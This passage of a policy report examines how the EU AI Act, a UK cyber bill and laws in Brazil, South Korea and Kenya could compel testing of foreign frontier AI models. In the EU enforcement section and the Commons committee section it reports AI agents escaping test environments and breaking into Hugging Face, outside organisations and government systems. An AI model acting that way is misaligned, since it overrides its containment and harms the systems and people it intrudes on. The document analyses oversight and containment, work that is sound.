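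Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. It used vetted security partners during that time. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names the universities and companies that helped test the model, all of them Chinese. A foreign government could have been an unannounced partner, but there is no public sign that Z.ai or any other Chinese developer has given one early access.

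If the two institutes had found something alarming in Kimi K3, they could have warned Moonshot and the public, but neither government could have stopped the release. Most tests happen even later. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after the weights were released, and by then anyone could have copied them. A government can still help defenders at that stage. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute suggests that organisations deciding which software flaws to fix first should consider what AI models can exploit, along with the usual data on each flaw and whether they use the affected product. It warns against delaying a fix just because its tests found no strong ability to exploit the flaw.

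Independent testing of new models depends on developers continuing to publish weights. Alibaba released its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without the weights, so foreign governments can test it only as customers or with the company's help. If its Chinese competitors do the same, CAISI will have no more independent access to the best Chinese models than AISI has to the best American ones. China's export law could also make it hard for Chinese developers to help CAISI.

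## How the EU AI Act reaches developers outside the EU

A government that cannot download a model or persuade its developer to share it can try to order access. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to those models and fine companies that refuse. By early December, it had sent several developers demands for information, but nobody had reported a demand for access to a model.

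Article 88 makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. National governments in the EU, such as France's or Germany's, therefore have to ask the Commission if they want to use the Act to get a model tested.

### Which developers the Act covers

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this includes offering the model through an API, as a download, through a cloud service or in an application. A Californian company whose servers are all in Texas therefore comes under the Act once customers in Lisbon can use its model.

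All these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though the requirements are lighter for open-source models. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes as risks of large-scale harm, such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act as passed in 2024 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold Schwab and colleagues use for frontier models, so the class should include every frontier model on sale in Europe.

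A developer can avoid the Act's requirements by keeping its model off the EU market, because the Act then gives the Commission no authority over the model.

### A representative in the EU

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the appointment must be made by written mandate, which the AI Office can ask to see. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation available to the AI Office for ten years.

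The AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the developer, which avoids a dispute over serving legal documents like 4chan's with Ofcom. *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* requires the representative to resign and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the Act. An outside law firm might well do so, but a subsidiary of the developer probably would not.

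Developers of open-source models need a representative only if the model poses systemic risk. Moonshot and Z.ai would therefore need one for any such model they offer in Europe, even though anyone can download the weights.

A developer that refused to appoint an authorised representative would be breaking the Act from the day it launched its model in the EU, and the Commission could fine it or order it to appoint one.

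### Documents first, then the model

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act already requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may first hold talks (a "structured dialogue" in the Act) with the developer.

The developer could object that a question has nothing to do with compliance, or that it concerns research the Act doesn't cover. If the developer instead fails to answer, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it for that alone. Testers who rely on agreements cannot fine a company that tells them little about its training data or safeguards.

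Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks in the EU. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but Article 92 does not require the board's consent. A warning from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt an investigation of systemic risk. The Commission can then request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must include its legal basis, the reasons for it, a deadline and the possible fines.

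In July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for using this power, which allow far more than ordinary API access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to the model's weights, to the infrastructure that hosts it and to its internal state while it runs, which testers may inspect and modify. Access may include everything the developer's own employees have, including any version without safeguards. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, which prevents a developer from complying on paper while providing access too slow for testing.

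The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of the testers' activity. A developer normally sees every question that reaches its servers, and could use the questions to train the model to pass. With the logs off, the Commission could reuse the same questions on the next model.

The developer still has several possible objections:

- **The weights.** Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, so a developer could argue that the Commission's rules exceed the Act. The Commission would rely on the phrase about "further appropriate technical means", and probably has the better argument, but no court has ruled on it.
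- **Proportion.** The rules require access to suit the purpose of the evaluation. A developer could offer an API and say that it is enough.
- **The testers.** The Commission may appoint outside experts, and the developer may challenge their independence. The Commission has to consider any contract that an expert has had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who got their experience by working for developers.

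A developer might also say that American law forbids it to comply. While the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was in force, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to give the AI Office access to Fable 5. The Act has no express exception for this, though the Commission must keep any fine proportionate and might impose a small one or none.

If the developer still refuses, the Commission can issue orders and fines, but it cannot seize the model. Articles 91 to 93 do not authorise it to search offices even inside the EU, and it has no power to do so in California.

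### Orders and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. A developer that refused the evaluation to avoid such an order could still have its model restricted, because that power does not depend on an evaluation in the same way. If the developer offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the case (*Article 93, EU AI Act*).

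In urgent cases, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and the Commission has provisionally found that the developer broke the Act.

A developer of a closed model can carry out such an order by turning off access in the EU. A developer of an open-weight model can stop new downloads from its own page but cannot remove the copies that people already have. The Commission can fine a foreign developer that ignores the order, but only the developer can switch off its servers abroad.

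The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine. If T is the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, the most the Commission can impose is

maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is three percent of turnover, or €600 million, because that is more than €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, three percent is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

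The smaller company therefore faces a higher maximum fine relative to its size, equal to about 27 days of sales, compared with 11 for the larger one. Fast-growing companies also face a lower maximum relative to their current sales. If the larger company's sales doubled to €40 billion in the year of the fine, the maximum would still be €600 million, or 1.5 percent of current turnover. A developer that expected to earn several billion from an early launch might treat that as a cost of doing business.

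The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. Refusing access is itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission can fine a developer for withholding a model that later turns out to be safe. The Commission must also consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice.

It is unclear whether the Commission can impose a daily penalty until a developer complies, as Ofcom did with 4chan. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in a sentence about setting amounts, but does not specify when the Commission may impose one or at what rate. The July rules also mention such payments but do not specify either.

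The procedure for fining a company leaves enough time to punish it but is far too slow for testing a model before its successor comes out. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus evidence. The company can then challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and most of its investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

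Fines under the Act should be easier to collect than Ofcom's were, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries in Ireland and customers across the EU. A Chinese developer that only publishes weights may have no subsidiary or customers there.

### When the power begins

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, described the plan to rely on warnings from the scientific panel in the meantime. The power to evaluate models began on 2 August 2026, and the detailed rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this extension does not cover frontier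 models released in 2026.

For each new model, the Article 92 power probably begins when the developer first offers it in the EU. Article 92 covers general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition of these, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before release. A developer ordered to hand over an unreleased model could cite both passages.

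The Commission could argue that the Act lets the AI Office test a model before launch. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, calls for developers to evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which could be months before launch. But these passages cover what developers should do, and none clearly lets the AI Office test the model itself before launch. A safer reading is that once the model is on sale, the Commission may demand the records of the developer's earlier tests.

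The AI Office has a right to deep access after a model's release, while AISI often gets access before release despite having no right to it. Testing after release can still lead to a recall or better safeguards, but it cannot stop a thief or terrorist from using the model in the first weeks.

The Act's reach may depend heavily on what counts as a model. Anthropic's two versions of one model in September 2026, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, had the same weights. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so Anthropic could say that it had never placed that version on the EU market, but Fable 5.1 went on general sale. If the weights are the model and the safeguards are an addition to it, the Commission could evaluate the weights through Fable 5.1 and ask to see them without the extra safeguards. Nobody is known to have tried this argument, which would give the AI Office access to the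 version that AISI could not get.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Commission's FAQ treats internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that screens every request from European customers might meet that test. One that only helps researchers in San Francisco design the next model probably would not, though it may be the company's strongest model. The Commission could argue that the Act still applies, because a recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the recital does not explain how a model used only in San Francisco has been placed on the EU market.

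### What the code of practice asks for before release

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills the gap before launch. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess a model's systemic risks before placing it on the market and to report the results to the AI Office. They also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

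The AI Office therefore receives a description of the tests at about the time of launch, but not the model. The developer chooses the evaluators and, under the code, should give them "appropriate access". RUSI criticises the code for not defining this phrase, although the code does include a suggested number of days for most evaluations.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. A company that has not signed must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

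### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers, but later said the first requests had gone to those behind the most advanced models around the world.

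Two incidents made the requests more urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies over these incidents. The companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech in Dublin, also on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor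 the use of their models. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission had wanted to know whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December neither investigation had formally opened.

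The main legal dispute will probably be over the research exemption. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The answer may differ between the two companies. Article 2 exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so the exemption does not obviously apply to a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents broke into real companies, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended setting, and nobody planned these break-ins. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This suggests that the company took the Act's duties seriously, though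 a careful lawyer might advise notifying the EU even if those duties did not apply.

The companies could also object that the penalties were not in force when they acted. Both disclosed the incidents in July, when the duties already existed but before the power to impose fines began on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company's containment was still inadequate after that date, or that its answers in the autumn were misleading.

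The Commission has so far asked how developers test and contain their models, but it has not publicly used Article 92 to test one. In November the AI Office was still inviting experts to a workshop on what the European Commission's *Call for participants* calls "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The office may also be short of staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, well under half the size of AISI's technical staff.

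### The case against relying on the Act

Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation, argues that the Act has faltered. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his view, the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act, and enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also thinks that rules for foreign technology companies worked better when fewer people in Washington were paying attention.

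His point about delay is only partly right for frontier models. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but it also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the date originally set in 2024, though the Commission has been slower to use them.

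Enforcing the Act against American developers carries political risk. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the danger was the American government treating enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests", as he said it had with the EU's rules on digital markets (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). If the Commission fears this reaction, it may choose cases in which the developer has already admitted that something went wrong, as OpenAI and Anthropic had. Ordering access to a model that has harmed nobody would be harder to defend to the US government, though testing is most useful at that stage.

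The July rules also give companies a specific reason to be reluctant to deal with a regulator. A company that voluntarily supplies documents for a formal case is taken to agree that the Commission may show them to whoever is accused in that case, normally through outside lawyers and experts. Even though the rules protect business secrets, Anthropic might therefore hesitate to volunteer documents that could be used in a case against OpenAI. A company that gives the same documents to AISI does not run this risk.

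Companies and testers can both read the EU's rules in advance, whereas the American preview relies on a secret threshold. A developer knows the grounds for an evaluation, has a right to reasons and a hearing, and can challenge the decision in court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act. Testers' statutory right should also be harder to take away than AISI's access was in September 2026.

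That reply is persuasive about the terms of access, but less persuasive about whether access will happen. In the autumn, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release because OpenAI allowed it to, while the AI Office was reading letters about events in July. Developers can also predict the largest fine they would face from the EU, but not how the White House would respond if they complied.

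## Proposals in the United Kingdom and elsewhere to compel testing

AISI has tested dozens of models but has no power to demand them. British ministers have talked since 2024 about making testing compulsory, and in October 2026 they proposed a limited power in a cybersecurity bill. The European Commission can demand a foreign model for testing but has not publicly done so.

No law gives AISI any powers. Ministers set it up in 2023 without an act of Parliament, and they could close it the same way. Its website, which carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the government disbanded that department in July. The reorganisation may matter little to the testers, but it shows how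 freely a prime minister can rearrange an institute without a statutory basis.

### From a promised AI bill to a clause in a cyber bill

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Three months later, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration.

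In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister offered a "regulation for growth Bill" and praised AISI's work on international safeguards (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Ministers were more worried by the autumn, when AISI temporarily lost access to new American models. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks, and that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan,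 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He did not promise a power to require companies to provide models for testing, but said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance to get near misses reported and AI incidents properly understood.

### What the October clause would do

The bill updates 2018 regulations that impose security duties on operators of essential services, such as energy and drinking water, and on some online businesses. It extends the regulations to data centres and firms that run other companies' computer systems. Peers had already tried in August to find out whether the bill covered generative AI models, through an amendment listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

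The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. She wrote that the government would have "very broad discretion to inspect AI companies", could test their platforms or require them to test their own models, and could penalise companies that refused.

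Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more mildly, as a way to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would follow it with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Both accounts can be right if the clause lets ministers make rules later. In that case, no developer would have to hand over a model when the bill became law, and how much power the government gained would depend on regulations it has yet to write.

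According to Smith, the most likely way to bring in a developer is through an energy company or data centre that uses its AI model, because the developer could then count as a "critical supplier". Under the bill as introduced in November 2025, a regulator has to designate the supplier, and can do so only if the company supplies the operator directly and relies on computer systems to do it. A failure or attack affecting those systems must also be capable of disrupting the service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

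Anthropic might meet these conditions if a British electricity network relied on Claude to keep the lights on. The test works less well for the models that most concern AISI:

- **Unreleased models.** No British operator depends on a model that nobody can buy. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so its use could not have made Anthropic a critical supplier in Britain. A British regulator could try the same route through Fable 5.1 as the Commission, if an operator relied on that model.
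- **Open-weight models.** Smith thinks the developer of an open-weight model could be covered too. But an energy company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers gets no continuing service from the developer, and an attack on the developer's computers would not disrupt it.
- **Biological risks.** The bill protects computer systems. A model that helps somebody grow a pathogen may pose no threat to any operator's network, although AISI tests for that ability.

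The October clause could widen these conditions, or ministers could widen them later by regulation. Unless either happens, the bill is much better suited to investigating after something has gone wrong at a British company than to testing a model before release.

The bill's other powers are stronger but depend on a specific danger. The bill lets a minister give directions to regulated companies on national security grounds, and a government amendment in the August list describes the relevant part as covering "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". A minister could use such a direction against a known threat, but it would be an awkward basis for routinely testing every new model to find out whether it was a threat.

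As introduced, the bill set the maximum fine for serious breaches at the higher of £17 million and 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The percentage rose to 10 for disobeying a national security direction. If ministers applied the same limits to AI developers, a company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million for a serious breach, or £2 billion for disobeying a direction.

The bill's reach abroad is less new than Smith's article suggests. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the businesses it brings into scope are covered if they provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. The Online Safety Act has similar reach, but Ofcom still has not collected its fines from 4chan. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to ignore a fine because both have offices in London and British customers. The power would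 be easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but its parent company already lets AISI test its models.

Smith also warned that Monday 26 October would probably be Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause. Her warning was reasonable. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the Commons finished its main work on the bill on 16 June, four months before the clause existed, and that the Lords held their detailed committee sittings in early September. But Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the bill returned to the Commons, where MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and that the Lords would consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December. As of 5 December the bill was not yet law.

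The government may learn more about foreign models through a less disputed part of the bill. Regulated companies would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give details within 72, even if it had not yet disrupted their services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority, would also receive the reports. If a foreign AI agent broke into a British data centre, the government would learn about it from a company it can fine, without asking the developer for anything, but only after the break-in.

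### The Commons committee's case for a power of access

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, a month after the government tabled its clause. The report still lists the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British law. The committee would be unlikely to have listed that gap if the clause had given AISI or anyone else a general right to test models. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition politics.

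The committee praises AISI's work and credits voluntary cooperation with making it possible. But it objects that cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last may be the most serious, because even if AISI received every model on time, a company could still release one that AISI had found dangerous. Other gaps on the committee's list therefore concern independent checks of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment.

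The committee also wants controls on how developers use and contain models before release. It cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Investigators with only a right to test the finished model would have learned little about those incidents. They would have needed the developer's records and an explanation of how it had set up the tests.

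The committee recognises that these measures would be difficult for the UK to carry out. Its report states that most of the strongest models come from firms based in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", and that open-weight models are easy to adopt and hard to control once released.

The committee suggests that Britain may need to combine five approaches, including targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It proposes giving the regulatory work to a separate body, so AISI would remain a technical tester.

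Ministers seem to want international principles to come before a British AI bill. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer, has indicated this preference, according to a December report in Business Quarter. Britain plans to seek the principles through a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, addressed their letter to Burnham on 29 November, the day before he publicly called on nations to agree that humans must stay in control of AI.

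There is a decent case for Burnham's order, since American agreement would remove the main obstacle to British testing and an act of Parliament would not. But an international agreement could take years, and until then AISI would have the same voluntary access that failed in September. The committee is pursuing both at once, having published its domestic recommendations together with a call for evidence on a global convention. This approach seems wiser, because Britain could draft a testing law while it negotiated.

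### Would a legal power help AISI or hurt it?

Supporters' best evidence for compulsion is what happened in September. AISI had years of good relations with Anthropic and no power to fine anyone, but neither secured it access to Mythos 5.1.

A legal duty might also have helped Anthropic. The White House had made an informal request, and a company under a binding British order could have replied that it had no choice. But the company would obey an American export order before a British one. A British duty would therefore be better than none, but it would be most useful against the mildest kind of American pressure.

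A statute would also treat companies alike. At present, a developer that lets AISI test its models risks an embarrassing report or a delay, while a competitor that doesn't take part avoids both risks. If every developer selling in Britain had to take part, cooperating would be less of a competitive disadvantage. This argument is weaker for Chinese developers that publish weights and have no British business, because they could ignore the duty.

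Opponents of compulsory testing can point to AISI's record of early access to models, which the EU's AI Office has not matched despite its power to fine. Companies have also told AISI about weaknesses in their safeguards. Their lawyers would be much more wary of such disclosures if a colleague of the tester could use them to justify a fine.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Office had held its powers for only four months by December, and AISI has had longer to build relationships and hire experts. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, cannot fine AI developers under the AI Act either, yet it received Mythos 5 only after release. Nationality, expertise and relations with Washington may explain the difference in access as much as fear of regulators does.

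Opponents also fear that companies would release models in Britain late or not at all. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but a testing law cannot explain the British figure because Britain had none for frontier models. The extra four percentage points in the EU are a better indication of how heavier regulation might affect releases, though the AI Act is only one of several European laws that could have caused the delays.

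A quarrel with the developers could set back the British government's efforts to secure its own software. Narayan reported that two government pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. He wants to extend this work urgently using the most advanced AI, which mostly comes from the companies that a testing law would regulate.

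The separate regulator that the committee proposes would answer part of the objection. British cybersecurity already works roughly this way. The NCSC advises companies and helps them after attacks, while other bodies enforce the rules. In 2023 the NCSC agreed with the Information Commissioner, who can fine companies over data breaches, that it would not pass on information a company had shared in confidence without first seeking the company's consent. AISI could make the same promise.

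The promise would be hard to keep if AISI found a model dangerous and the company disagreed, because the regulator would need AISI's results to stop the release. The regulator could order a second test under its own powers, but that would take time, and it would probably have to hire some of the same few experts. Companies might also worry about what happens to their information afterwards. Telecompaper reports that the government plans to limit international sharing under the cyber bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which together still include more than 30 countries.

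The most promising design is probably a reserve power, under which AISI would keep asking for access and the regulator could order it only if a company refused without a good reason. Most companies would never receive an order, and AISI would negotiate from a stronger position. But developers might treat every request as a threat and involve lawyers from the start. Nobody has good evidence on how they would react, because no government has yet combined a tester as capable as AISI with a regulator that can compel access.

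### Duties on foreign developers in Brazil, South Korea and Kenya

Countries that have no AISI have also considered imposing duties on foreign developers. Under most of their rules, the developer evaluates its own model, so even full compliance would give the government documents but not access to the model.

A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would require the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to document the tests it had carried out and the risks that remained before offering the model commercially. The bill would limit fines to 2 percent of the company's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais, or about $10 million. A developer with no Brazilian revenue would therefore have little to fear from a fine, and a large developer could easily afford one. Brazil could also suspend the system, but a company that never intended to sell there would lose nothing.

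South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with developers that have no presence in the country. It requires foreign AI companies above certain size thresholds to appoint a local representative, so officials have someone to send an order to. But the largest administrative fine under the act is 30 million won, about $20,000. OpenAI might comply to protect its reputation and its Korean business, but the fine would hardly affect its decision. A smaller developer with few Korean users might not have to appoint a representative.

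Kenya's draft AI Bill 2026 would also place evaluation duties on foreign providers. Kenyan courts have already allowed a case against a company that denied being in the country. Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator in Nairobi, sued Meta, which argued that it had no office in Kenya and did not trade there. A court ruled in 2023 that he could sue the company anyway, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024.

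Motaung's case had a stronger link to Kenya than a testing regulator's would, because he had moderated Meta's content in Nairobi. A Californian developer that had never hired anyone in Kenya could argue more strongly than Meta that Kenya had no jurisdiction over its unreleased model. Even if the developer lost, Kenya would have the same trouble collecting a fine as Ofcom has had with 4chan.

The Kenyan government has more control over the banks, phone companies and ministries in Nairobi that use foreign models than over the models' developers. It could forbid these organizations to use a model until they had evidence of an independent evaluation, which they would then request from the developer. The developer would have to decide whether to provide it or lose those customers.

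## Using market access to win cooperation

Kenya could bar its own banks and ministries from using a foreign model without going to a court in California. The threat of such a ban is a form of market-access leverage, a state's ability to win cooperation by making it a condition of entering or staying in its market.

A government can close part of its market by not buying a model, which doesn't require passing a law. Schwab and colleagues point to Japan's 2026 procurement guideline, which lists the evidence a supplier of generative AI must provide, wherever the model comes from. A ministry could add a test by its own institute to that list. Regulators can also ask Apple and Google to remove an app from their local stores, though people can usually still reach the service through a browser. The European Commission has the broadest power, since it can order a developer to withdraw a model from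 the whole EU market.

Customers sometimes put pressure on developers too. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) distinguishes companies that the Act legally covers from those that have to meet its requirements in practice, because an EU client has written them into a contract or will not buy otherwise. The contract does not make the supplier subject to the whole Act, but a large bank may be able to get test results from an American developer that the bank's own government could not.

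### When a developer would give in

A simple model shows what the developer has to weigh. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A developer that cares only about money gives a state access if

C + H < pV

where C is the cost of giving access, H is the penalty its home government may impose for doing so, p is the chance that the state shuts it out if it refuses, and V is the profit it would then lose.

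Suppose the developer makes $400 million a year in profit in the country and sees a 5 percent chance of losing one year's profit if it refuses access. Refusing has an expected cost of 0.05 × $400 million, or $20 million. Giving access costs $5 million in engineers' time and security. If the home government has no objection, H is zero and the developer cooperates, because $5 million is less than $20 million.

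Now suppose the home government does object, and the developer expects this to cost it $50 million in lost contracts and delayed licences. Cooperation now costs $55 million, so the developer refuses. The testing state would have to raise the chance of exclusion to nearly 14 percent to change the developer's mind.

H can be large even if no law forbids cooperation. In September 2026 the White House made only a request, but six months earlier the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a different dispute. An American developer could reasonably estimate H at well above $50 million.

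The chance of exclusion depends on what the state would lose. Suppose hospitals, the tax office and most software companies come to rely on the model, and the developer's profit in the country doubles to $800 million. A ban would disrupt hospitals and tax collection, and the developer knows that ministers would hesitate to impose one, so the state can lose leverage even though the developer has more profit at stake. If p, the chance of exclusion, falls to half a percent, the threat puts only $4 million of expected profit at risk, and the developer refuses to cooperate even without pressure from its home country.

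A state can slow this decline by staying able to switch to another company's model, or to an open one on its own servers. Britain may find that hard, because its government wants to use the most advanced models to find flaws in its own software. Any government would do better to ask for testing rights before it signs a contract than after its departments have spent two years building on the product.

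The model leaves out some costs. A developer that opens its model to one mid-sized state can expect requests from many others, so the real C may be much higher than the cost of meeting the first request. The testers might also find something that delays the launch everywhere.

### The fight over Chinese audit papers

The closest precedent comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies that sell shares to American investors, including auditors in other countries. According to the law firm Orrick (2022), China refused for more than a decade to let the PCAOB inspect the audits of Chinese companies listed in the United States. The Chinese authorities cited state-secrets laws, among other reasons, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2022). The American inspectors were in much the same position as a government that wants to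 test a foreign model. They had a legitimate interest in files held in another country, but that country's government would not let them inspect them.

Congress responded in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the Act, the PCAOB decides each year whether it can fully inspect audit firms in a jurisdiction. According to a statement published by CCH, if the local authorities prevent full inspections for three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must ban trading in the shares of companies that use those firms. In March 2022, the SEC began naming the companies at risk. China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records* reports that the list had reached 173 companies by 13 December, including Alibaba, Baidu and the oil company Sinopec.

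China began to make concessions in April 2022, when its securities regulator proposed looser confidentiality rules for companies listed abroad. On 26 August the two sides signed an agreement that, according to the law firm Vedder Price, let the PCAOB alone choose which audit firms to inspect and gave it access to their complete working papers. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, was careful to say that the agreement granted complete access "on paper".

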